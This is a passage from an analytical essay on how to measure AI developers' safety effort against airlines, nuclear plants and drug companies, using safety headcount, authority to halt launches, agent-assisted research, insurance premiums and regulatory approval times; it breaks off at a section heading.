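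Job advertisements are an even less useful measure of safety staff, because Denain and Hutcheson don't separate safety roles from other roles. In early March 2026, research of every kind made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its list, which implies roughly 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. Some of those 50 may have been safety jobs, and other safety jobs may have been listed under headings such as security or policy. One advertisement may also lead to several hires or none.

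Like safety spending as a share of revenue, the share of staff who work on safety can fall as the business grows, even if nobody leaves the safety team. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs grew from 17 to 31 percent of advertised roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

### Safety work without a safety title

An airline's safety department investigates incidents, audits procedures and looks for warning signs in flight data. It is usually small, and counting only staff with safety titles might give an airline a lower share than an AI company. That count would leave out the airline's pilots, who work to avoid accidents on every flight, and its maintenance engineers, who decide whether a repaired aircraft is fit to fly.

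Cabin crew are an even clearer case. US rules set the minimum number of flight attendants by the number of seats, so that there are enough to evacuate the aircraft. A plane with 180 seats needs at least four. Flight attendants also serve drinks and sell snacks, which makes their wages a joint cost, but the airline couldn't legally fly passengers without them even if it served nothing.

There seems to be no reliable published figure for the share of staff who work on safety at nuclear plants or airlines. Nuclear plants usually sort their staff by function, and some of those functions serve both safety and production. Radiation protection staff plainly work on safety, but control room operators produce electricity by keeping the reactor within its limits, and a maintenance worker might fix both a backup cooling pump and a steam turbine on the same day.

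US regulations can be used to estimate a rough minimum share for nuclear plants. The NRC requires at least ten armed responders inside a nuclear site at all times, and at least four licensed operators on each shift at a site with one running reactor. Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. That makes about 42 responders and 17 operators, before any allowance for holidays or training. A US plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, so the responders alone make up 5 to 8 percent of staff, and the responders and operators together make up 7 to 12 percent.

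Glass.ai counted people who keep AI systems secure, so it is fair to count guards who protect a reactor from attack. Guards alone make up a larger share of a nuclear plant's staff than the 3.4 percent who work on safety at the AI companies. This isn't strong evidence that the plant's operator puts more effort into safety, because the plant needs guards around the clock and its staff doesn't include the people who designed the reactor, whereas an AI developer employs its own designers.

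A drug company's staff count can leave out safety work done by contractors. European Union law requires a company that sells medicines to have a qualified person responsible for monitoring their safety, but the company can outsource much of the work of processing reports of side effects. A company that does this work itself will have more safety staff than one that pays a contractor to do it equally well. As with airlines and nuclear plants, there seems to be no reliable industry-wide figure.

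### The power to stop a launch

Olson notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for its Claude models, and presents this as a sign of how little the company invests in safety. The same fact could also show how much one person can do, since the document is meant to guide Claude's behaviour everywhere. Similarly, her column reports that a core team of about a dozen people, about 0.3 percent of DeepMind's staff, did most of the company's work on protein folding, which won a share of a Nobel Prize.

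A safety team also needs someone to act on its findings, which did not happen before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because freezing weather was forecast and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly below 53°F (12°C). After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. A seal failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

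The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion before the launch, and that staff cuts had seriously limited NASA's safety work. Of the 20 people on the chief engineer's staff at headquarters, one spent 25 percent of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent 10 percent on its safety.

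NASA had too few safety staff, but hiring more would not have saved Challenger if the new staff, like the existing ones, had been left out of the decision. The engineers who took part had correctly identified the danger but could only advise. An airline captain has much more power, because US law makes the captain the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. Reactor operators can likewise shut down a reactor they think is unsafe.

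Formal authority can still be weak in practice. After Challenger, NASA set up a separate safety office that reported to the head of the agency. When the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding and had too little independence from it.

Former employees of AI companies told Olson that they had rarely seen a model held back over safety concerns. They may not have seen every decision, but their accounts bear on whether safety concerns can stop a release, which headcount does not measure. It would help to know who at each company can block a release, how often they have done so and who can overrule them. Team size would still matter, because a person with a veto needs others to find the problems. Thiokol's warning, for example, came from engineers who had spent months studying the seals.

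### When AI agents do the research

Headcount measures effort best when people do most of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and CSET finds that such systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies.

According to Anthropic's study of its own workforce, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) passed its employees in total working hours in March 2026. Financial Express reports that by August, agents directed by employees were working about six hours for every human hour. In research, the ratio was 19 to one.

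These hours don't represent equal amounts of work. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of every agent, including helper agents it started, but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. Ten agents that spend an hour pursuing the same bad idea therefore count as ten hours. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that two of the study's four authors are economists at Anthropic. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its agents are busy.

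Even a much lower ratio would be a problem for comparisons based on staff. Suppose two developers each have 50 safety researchers and 500 capability researchers, so safety makes up 9 percent of research staff at both. At one company, every researcher directs the same amount of agent work. At the other, capability researchers get 19 agent hours for each hour of their own, while safety researchers get 5. Safety then accounts for 9 percent of combined human and agent hours at the first company and 3 percent at the second. Unlike a staff count, Anthropic's compute figures would reflect a difference like this.

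Agents can also contribute to safety research without increasing the number of safety staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended safety research problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap on the task in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in a week.

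If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents used ten times as many hours to get about four times the result. At roughly $22 an hour, the agents were probably still much cheaper. But the test covered a single task on which the researchers could score progress, and the company that ran it also sells the agents. The test provides little evidence about safety problems where nobody knows how to tell good answers from bad ones.

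Agents also make comparisons over time unreliable. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code isn't necessarily more progress, but 100 engineers in 2026 are clearly not the same input as 100 engineers two years earlier. Junior employees also fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires, so the average new technical hire is now more experienced.

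Headcount may remain a good measure of one kind of safety work, checking what the agents do. In Anthropic's study, about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions with Claude was spent waiting for a person to respond. Engineering and research employees would need an estimated 424 hours a week to read everything Claude produced in those sessions, more than ten times a normal working week. If people have to review the agents' work before anyone can trust it, the number of qualified reviewers could limit safety more than the amount of research does.

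### Anthropic's transfers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delaying its next large training run. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved, mainly from teams that train models or run them for customers, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The new group includes some senior technical leaders, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes everyone in it as a technical employee.

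The press accounts don't include the number of people already working on safety, though Anthropic presumably knows it. If the company still had only the 119 that Glass.ai found in March, transferring another 100 would increase its safety staff by 84 percent. If a tenth of its 5,300 employees already worked on safety, the increase would be 19 percent. Either way, safety's share of the total workforce would rise by about two percentage points, so the announcement is better evidence of the change in Anthropic's effort than of its level.

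Transfers are better evidence of effort than relabelling, because the company gives up the work those people were doing before. How much it gives up depends on whether it replaces them. Anthropic added about 3,300 employees in the year to September, or nine a day, and roughly half were probably technical. At that rate, it could replace 100 technical employees in about three weeks, though finding equally experienced people would take longer.

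Some of the work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Better security makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a dangerous model, but it also protects trade secrets from competitors. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and any large software company would want to fix many of those even if its product were harmless. Unless outsiders know how many of the 100 people transferred to security and how many to alignment, they can't tell how many are doing work that Anthropic would not otherwise have paid for.

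## What insurance prices reveal about safety

An insurer's price might be a better guide to safety than a company's own account of its budget or staff. Before agreeing to cover Anthropic, an insurer could ask what work the transferred employees now do, and it would lose money if it misjudged the answer. The premium is useful only as evidence of the insurer's estimate of the risk. It isn't safety investment, because paying it moves the cost of an accident to someone else without making the accident less likely.

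### How an insurer builds a premium

To set a price, an insurer starts with the pure premium, which covers its expected payouts. It then adds its expenses, a profit, and a charge for uncertainty, in case its estimate is wrong or many claims arrive at once. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives 40 to 60 percent as a typical target for the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, so the pure premium is often only about half the price.

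Suppose an insurer expects to pay $300,000 a year in claims on one company's policy. It adds $100,000 for expenses, $50,000 for profit and $150,000 for uncertainty, and charges $600,000. A second company has a safer product, with expected claims of only $100,000, but its technology is new, so the insurer adds $350,000 for uncertainty. With the same expenses and profit, this company also pays $600,000. Outsiders usually see at most the total, so they can't tell how much of it reflects expected claims and how much reflects the insurer's uncertainty.

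### Does a safer company pay less?

Insurers lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. If both pressures work, prices should settle near expected claims plus the insurer's own costs, and a careful company should pay less than a careless one.

This can happen only if the insurer knows the risk exists. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover, Trout reports, although the danger to the airport had not grown nearly that much. The old price was low because insurers had never considered an attack on that scale.

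Insurers do better with rare events that they have recognised in advance. Life insurers plan for epidemics and came through Covid fairly well, while business interruption insurers took heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. In cyber insurance, the NotPetya attack of 2017 led to about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4 percent. Frontier AI has some recognised dangers, such as cyberattacks, and probably others that nobody has identified.

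Insurers could collect the right total across a market while charging a careful bank and a careless bank the same amount, so accurate pricing overall doesn't prove that they can rank customers by risk. Trout accepts that the record of cyber insurance shows little about how accurately insurers price individual companies.

A liability insurer also pays only when the law makes its customer pay. Suppose a product does $10 million of harm a year and victims recover half of it, so the insurer expects to pay $5 million. If a court ruling makes negligence harder to prove and victims recover only a tenth, expected payouts fall to $1 million, but the product is as dangerous as before. Companies can also lower payouts by hiring lawyers. Research that Trout cites found that cyber insurers paid for lawyers who buried damaging information, and that employment insurers coached managers more on avoiding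 lawsuits than on treating staff fairly.

### The effect of a coverage limit

Every policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. For a single possible accident, the calculation is:

pure premium = yearly chance of the accident × the loss or the limit, whichever is smaller

A company with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss has an expected loss of $10 million a year. If its policy has a $300 million limit, the insurer's expected payout is $300,000 a year, or 3 percent of the expected loss. The table compares four invented companies that all have this limit.

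| Size of the possible loss | Yearly chance | Expected loss a year | Insurer's expected payout a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5 million | 1 in 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $300 million | 1 in 1,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $300,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $300,000 |

The company with frequent small accidents has the highest pure premium, even though the expected harm from the company that could cause a trillion-dollar disaster is 2,000 times as large.

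The limit also weakens the reward for safety. If the company facing a $10 billion loss halved its chance of an accident, the expected loss would fall by $5 million a year, but the insurer would save only $150,000 and would have no reason to offer a larger discount. If the company instead reduced the potential loss from $10 billion to $1 billion, its pure premium wouldn't change. The price therefore gives some indication of how likely a large accident is, but almost none of how bad it could be.

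### Nuclear liability under the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has limited liability for nuclear power accidents since 1957. Private insurers could then offer only $60 million of cover, and power companies and their suppliers indicated that they probably wouldn't enter the industry without some limit on their liability, according to an NRC report to Congress. The Price-Anderson Act added a $500 million government guarantee and capped liability at the total of $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the guarantee with payments that reactor owners would make after an accident. The replacement was complete by November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence.

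Today each nuclear site's own policy covers the first $500 million of the roughly $16.3 billion available after an accident, and reactor owners would pay the rest. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for the site policy in 2025 was about $1.1 million at a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites. Both are well under 1 percent of what a typical plant costs to run.

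As a rough estimate, if half of the $1.1 million covers expected payouts and every claim uses the full $500 million, the insurers are allowing for one such claim in about 900 years of operation at a site. Smaller claims would use up some of that money, so the implied chance of a full claim is lower.

The owners' later contributions aren't priced in advance. After an accident, the law would require owners to pay the same amount for every large reactor, however well they ran it. The Congressional Research Service notes that owners would pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. About 97 percent of the money available comes from these contributions, which don't vary with a plant's safety but do give each owner a financial reason to worry about safety at other plants.

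The 2011 Fukushima accident, which released radioactive material from three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at one US site would be capped at $47.8 billion. The site's own policy would cover less than 1 percent of the damage, so its premium does not reflect most of the cost of a worst-case accident. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say victims get a secure source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

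The amount of cover also depends on how the law counts reactors. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one reactor and owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, compared with $995.6 million for six large reactors. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, like the one NuScale has designed, would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere and would need at most $74 million of private cover. Differences in insurance costs between these plants would mostly reflect their legal categories.

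Comparing raw premiums over time can also be misleading, because policy limits change. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview by SWK on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an average site premium of about $1.3 million in 2022, when the policy limit was $450 million. By 2025 the premium had risen by about 15 percent and the limit by 11 percent, so the price per dollar of cover had risen by only about 4 percent.

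Nuclear insurers seem to judge risk well within the policy limit. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the site policies, inspects plants and can add a surcharge to the basic price. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with a mostly private safety index kept by the industry's own institute. He also describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The most recent government-commissioned study at the time had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of accident data found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

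The 1981 study offers the best evidence that a premium can contain real information, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, when American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years. An insurer could have reached a figure near 1 in 400 by dividing that one accident by those reactor-years.

### Airlines and drug companies

Airline premiums come closer to covering the whole risk, because the damage from one crash is usually limited. US rules in force in 2022 required at least $20 million of cover per aircraft for people and property on the ground. For passengers, they required $300,000 multiplied by three-quarters of the number of seats, or $40.5 million for a 180-seat aircraft. These minimums are low, since $300,000 is about 2 percent of the US transport department's value of a statistical life (VSL).

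Large airlines can buy much more coverage, and Trout puts the largest policies, including those for airlines, in the low billions of dollars. If a crash killed 180 people and each family received $5 million, the $900 million total would fit within a $2 billion limit. Halving the chance of such a crash would then halve the insurer's expected payout, and a useful safety metric should respond to risk in this way.

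Premiums would still differ between equally safe airlines, because courts in some countries award families far more than courts in others do. Airlines may also meet the US requirement by setting aside their own money, as SWK notes, which leaves no premium to compare.

Some drug companies have stopped buying product liability insurance. Merck had about $630 million of it for Vioxx, roughly 13 percent of the $4.85 billion it agreed to pay to settle claims over the drug. It later told investors that the cost of such insurance outweighed the likely benefits, and that it had none for products first sold after 1 August 2004. A company that bears its own losses has good reason to avoid them, but outsiders then have no independent price for its risk. There seems to be no reliable figure for liability premiums across the drug industry.

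Drugs can also cause injuries that appear years after a patient takes them. Trout finds that insurers struggle with such delays. Claims for asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s arrived decades later, too late for higher premiums to change the behavior that led to them.

For vaccines, the US government largely replaced lawsuits with a compensation fund. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The rate is the same for the safest vaccine and the riskiest, so it provides no information about safety.

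### What insurers offered AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary business policies probably covered most of the small losses that AI caused in 2025. Trout reports that insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for problems such as false answers and copyright claims. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers may therefore have been covering AI without charging for it, as they once did with terrorism.

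Insurers have begun to change the wording of their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies they sell to companies. An exclusion reduces the insurer's expected payout for AI to zero, so a company's premium could fall even as its AI became more dangerous.

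Insurers have long excluded many catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Limits on each claim reduce coverage further.

Some insurers now sell policies for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched one through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot starts giving many more wrong answers. The price of such a policy could be good evidence of how reliable one product is at one task, but it is weak evidence of the safety of the company that trained the underlying model.

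Frontier developers have disclosed little about their own insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which would mean paying claims from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic was already using its own money towards settling a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied. The settlement was $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, although the case involved no catastrophe.

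Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance may not be enough to cover liabilities from misuse, from its models' behaviour, or from their use in high-risk settings. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company as saying that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. The company also says it may be unable to buy some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

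Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that long lists are common. Still, the warning fits what insurers have been doing. The passages quoted in the two accounts give no policy limit or premium, and no frontier developer's premium seems to have been published.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that insurers can't easily see why an AI model behaves as it does, and that many companies build products on the same few models. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so one year's claims are fairly predictable. But a fault in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, and an insurer would add a large charge for that possibility even if the fault were unlikely.

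Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds might eventually provide more insurance capacity. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A traded bond would also put a public price on the risk of a defined AI disaster, which private insurance policies don't. The disaster would be hard to define, because a bond triggered by a particular event may pay out more or less than the actual damage.

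### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it doesn't have enough assets to pay the damages it would owe. Such a company has little reason to buy full insurance, because bankruptcy already protects its owners from part of the loss.

Suppose a company with $2 billion of assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. Victims and owners together face an expected loss of $10 million a year, but the owners can lose only $2 billion, so their own expected loss is $2 million a year. Full insurance would cost at least $10 million a year, so a company that cared only about money would refuse it.

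The same company would also spend too little on safety. A precaution that halved the chance of an accident would be worth $5 million a year to everyone combined but only $1 million to the owners, so they would reject it if it cost $3 million. If a law forced the company to buy full insurance, and the insurer could see the precaution, the premium would fall by about $5 million and the company would gain by taking the precaution. Without such a law, the companies most likely to leave victims unpaid are also the least likely to have a premium to study.

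Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental accidents, including Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, which found that compulsory insurance can improve results. Reactor owners may also be unable to pay, and most of the Price-Anderson money is available only if they can pay it after an accident. *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, examined the insurance cover for plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies are generally not responsible for their debts.

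To see whether AI developers are judgment-proof, Trout took $20 billion as the most liability insurance any company could realistically buy and asked which developers could pay that much on their own. In 2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion with annual sales of roughly $2 billion, might not have been able to.

By 30 June 2026, however, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures that thezvi quotes from the prospectus. That total is enough to pay $20 billion six times over. Anthropic has also promised to spend several times that total on compute, so victims of a disaster might have to compete with its suppliers for the money. It is still judgment-proof against a trillion-dollar loss.

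### Could insurers regulate frontier AI?

Trout asks whether insurers could make AI developers safer as well as pay for their accidents. The obvious problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, price differences and safety research outweigh that effect. Trout works for an AI insurer that would benefit from his proposal, although he says the company didn't fund the research.

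Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether insurance improves safety. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30 percent safer. But one study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, and insurers who cover company directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent misconduct.

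Trout argues that insurers do more to prevent accidents when they have a few large customers, when one accident could cost them a great deal, and when the law makes clear who has to pay. If liability is unclear, fighting claims can be a cheaper way to limit losses. Nuclear insurers have all of these reasons to inspect carefully. They also have no direct competitor, so no rival can take their customers by asking fewer questions or use their safety research for free.

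He finds several reasons why AI developers would take too little care without outside pressure. They are racing for a huge market, their safety research also helps competitors, and one company's disaster could damage the whole industry. He also expects founders of young companies to be overconfident. To his surprise, he concludes that developers' inability to pay for accidents is a smaller problem than these. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

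A discount on insurance premiums is unlikely to persuade an AI developer to delay a new model. At the price a single-reactor nuclear site pays per dollar of cover, $20 billion of insurance would cost $44 million a year. Even at ten times that price, it would cost less than 1 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. An insurer would have much more influence if the law required developers to have cover and the insurer could refuse to provide it.

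Trout wants a law requiring major developers to buy large amounts of cover for a few catastrophic risks, preferably from a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. American reactor owners already use a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, for the $1.06 billion of cover that each site must have for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have reason to insist on inspections and to share the cost of safety research. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone, since the developer would then be insuring itself.

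The main objection is that nobody has the data to price an AI catastrophe. Trout replies that even crude estimates would improve on the present situation, in which developers have reasons to play down future costs. This is a reasonable argument for charging developers something, but a weak one for treating the price as a measurement, because official and insurers' estimates of nuclear accidents once differed by a factor of 50.

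Another worry is that governments might leave the work to insurers and never develop their own expertise. Trout answers that private and public regulation can support each other, as when insurers lobbied for airbags. The nuclear example only partly supports him, because nuclear insurers work alongside a regulator that can close a plant, and the United States has no equivalent regulator for AI developers. The insurers' ratings also matched the NRC's findings, but this shows only that both could recognise a well-run plant, not whether the insurers made any plant safer.

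Insurance could not cover every risk. No insurer could pay claims after human extinction, and Trout accepts that liability insurance works badly when harm is spread thinly across society or when nobody can show who caused it.

A shared insurer could still be useful for ranking AI developers. If it sold them all the same cover, with the same limit and exclusions, a mistake in its estimate of the overall danger would raise or lower all their premiums together. Surcharges would still be highest for the companies its inspectors trusted least. But we could not use those surcharges to judge whether the safest AI developer was as careful as an average nuclear operator, because different insurers would have inspected them for different hazards under different laws.

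## How long regulators take to approve a product

Regulators in the older industries have more power over companies than insurers do, because they can keep a product off the market until they are satisfied with it. The company loses sales while it waits, so approval time (the time from a defined start, such as an application, to permission to sell or operate) seems a natural measure of safety investment. Regulators publish most of the dates, but it is hard to choose which start to use. A company develops and tests its product, prepares an application, and then waits for the regulator's review, and people quote the length of any of these stages as the approval time.

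### Three clocks on one drug

Leqembi is the Japanese company Eisai's treatment for early Alzheimer's disease. PolicyRisk's *LEQEMBI Gets Patent Boost* gives the FDA's official dates for testing and review, and Eisai announced when it submitted the first part of its application.

| Clock | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Testing in people | July 2010 | May 2022 | 11.8 years |
| Submitting the application | September 2021 | May 2022 | 7 months |
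| FDA review | May 2022 | January 2023 | 8 months |
| Start of testing to approval | July 2010 | January 2023 | 12.4 years |

Approval took eight months or more than twelve years, depending on when the count starts. The longer figure leaves out the laboratory and animal work before 2010, a stage that *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* puts at about 31 months for a typical drug. The end date is also debatable. The FDA granted accelerated approval, which relies on early evidence, in January 2023. It granted full approval that July, after seeing the results of a larger trial that was still running when Eisai applied.

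The FDA keeps this count because a drug's patent runs down while the company is still testing, and US law lets the company recover some of the lost time. The FDA counts the testing phase from the date a company may begin trials in people, and the approval phase from the date it first applies to sell the drug. The extension can cover half of the testing phase and all of the approval phase, up to five years. For Leqembi, the formula gives more than six years, before subtracting any time that passed before the patent existed. The company has asked for the full five, so twelve years overstates the patent time it lost.

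The day counts for other drugs suggest that they may have little to do with care. FDA (2024) counted 1,344 days of testing and 366 of review for Vyvgart, which treats a disease that weakens the muscles. PolicyRisk's *Determination of Regulatory Review Period for Purposes of Patent Extension; COBENFY* (2026) reports a similar review time of 367 days for Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug, but 11,384 days of testing, or 31 years. Nobody was testing anything for much of that time, because Eli Lilly tried one of Cobenfy's two ingredients in the 1990s and shelved it over side effects.

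The review can also take longer than the tests. PolicyRisk's *FDA Times FILSUVEZ Review for Patent Life Extension* lists 935 days of testing and 994 days of review for Filsuvez, a gel for people whose skin blisters easily. The FDA rejected the application in 2022, but the official review period continued until the agency approved the gel nearly two years later.

### Official figures for drugs, aircraft and reactors

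The FDA promises to review a novel drug within 12 months of submission, or within eight months if the drug has priority, according to Pink Sheet's *Everything's Special At US FDA*. People often quote 10 and six months because the official clock for novel drugs starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. Pink Sheet's *User Fee Goal Dates* adds that the FDA can take three more months if the company makes a major change to its application.

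| Product | Clock starts | Time to decision | Type of figure |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Novel drug, standard review | Application | 12 months | FDA goal |
| Novel drug, priority review | Application | 8 months | FDA goal |
| New aircraft type | Application | 5 to 9 years | FAA's typical range |
| New version of an existing aircraft | Application | 3 to 5 years | FAA's typical range |
| Reactor of an approved design at an existing nuclear site | NRC accepts the application | 25 months | Limit in a 2024 law |
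| Any new reactor | First required step | 18 months | Limit in a 2025 presidential order |

Actual drug review times stay close to the goals. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median of 11.7 months for novel products in 2024. The FDA calls its own medians estimates because a company may win approval years after first applying, which changes the median for its group. Drugs that never win approval have no approval time, so the median leaves out a regulator's refusals, which are perhaps its most important work.

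The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 set the 25-month limit on reactor reviews, and President Trump's order of May 2025 gave the NRC until November 2026 to write the 18-month limit into its rules. The order lets the NRC pause the countdown only if the applicant is at fault. Both figures are maximum review times and exclude the time companies spend preparing for a review.

The approval times in the table start at different stages of development, so they don't rank the industries by strictness. An aircraft maker applies years before its aircraft first flies, so the FAA's approval time includes most of the design work and all of the flight tests. A drug company applies after most of its trials are over. If the FDA counted from the start of human trials, as it does for patents, Leqembi's approval would have taken 12.4 years, and drugs would look slower than aircraft.

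### NuScale's design certification

NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors, began talking to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about its first design in 2008. It applied for certification on the last day of 2016, and the NRC accepted the application in March 2017. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020. The agency then took another 29 months, mostly for legal procedure, to turn its approval into a formal rule, which it published in January 2023. Approval therefore took 41 months if measured from acceptance of the application to the end of the safety review, six years from application to the published rule, or nearly 15 years from the first talks to the published rule.

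NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours developing the information for its application, though it would have needed much of the same engineering to build a reactor anyway. The certificate did not permit construction, since a power company must still obtain a licence for a particular site. By the time the NRC certified the 50-megawatt design, NuScale was trying to sell a 77-megawatt version. The NRC approved that version in May 2025, 22 months after accepting the application. It already knew the basic design, and this form of approval did not require a new rule.

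The first review of NuScale's design found real problems. In 2020 the NRC's advisory committee warned that, after some shutdowns, water low in boron could flow back into the core. Boron slows the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, so the reactor might have restarted. NuScale changed the design. The NRC also left three questions for later licence reviews, including whether the steam generator's tubes would withstand unstable flow. Finding the boron problem mattered more than the length of the review.

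### Does a longer approval make a product safer?

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. Five years is at the top of the normal range for a new version of an existing aircraft. In that time the FAA failed to catch a fatal flaw in MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

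The length of the review does not explain why the FAA missed the problem with MCAS. Boeing made the system about four times as powerful in 2016, late in the process, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA had also delegated most of the certification work to a unit of Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A sixth year of review under the same arrangements might well have led to the same approval. After the crashes, when the FAA knew which problems to look for, it spent 20 months and more than 60,000 hours of work on the redesigned aircraft.

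Covid vaccines took much less time. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, three weeks after the companies applied and about 11 months after they began work. They saved time by running stages of testing side by side and manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The US government reduced their financial risk by agreeing in July to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised them.

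The companies still ran a large trial, with about 44,000 participants, and the FDA wanted at least half of them to have had two months of follow-up after their last dose. The main result rested on 170 cases of Covid, 162 of them among people who had received the placebo. If Covid had been less common, collecting that many cases could have taken several years. The trial was quick partly because the disease was widespread, which had nothing to do with how careful anyone was.

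The trial could still miss rare side effects. In 2021, after millions of doses, health agencies found that the vaccine occasionally caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. As a rule of thumb, if a side effect appears in none of the people tested, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is three divided by the number of people. About 22,000 people in the trial received the vaccine, so a side effect that none of them had could still affect 1 person in 7,300. Following the same people for another year would have revealed side effects that take longer to appear, but only a bigger trial would have been much better at finding rare ones.

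Comparing many products at once doesn't settle the question either, because reviewers spend longest on the products that worry them. Products approved slowly could therefore have worse safety records even if the extra time helped. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn avoided part of this problem in a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If they were right, hurried decisions are dangerous, but it doesn't follow that long reviews are safe.

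### What else sets the pace

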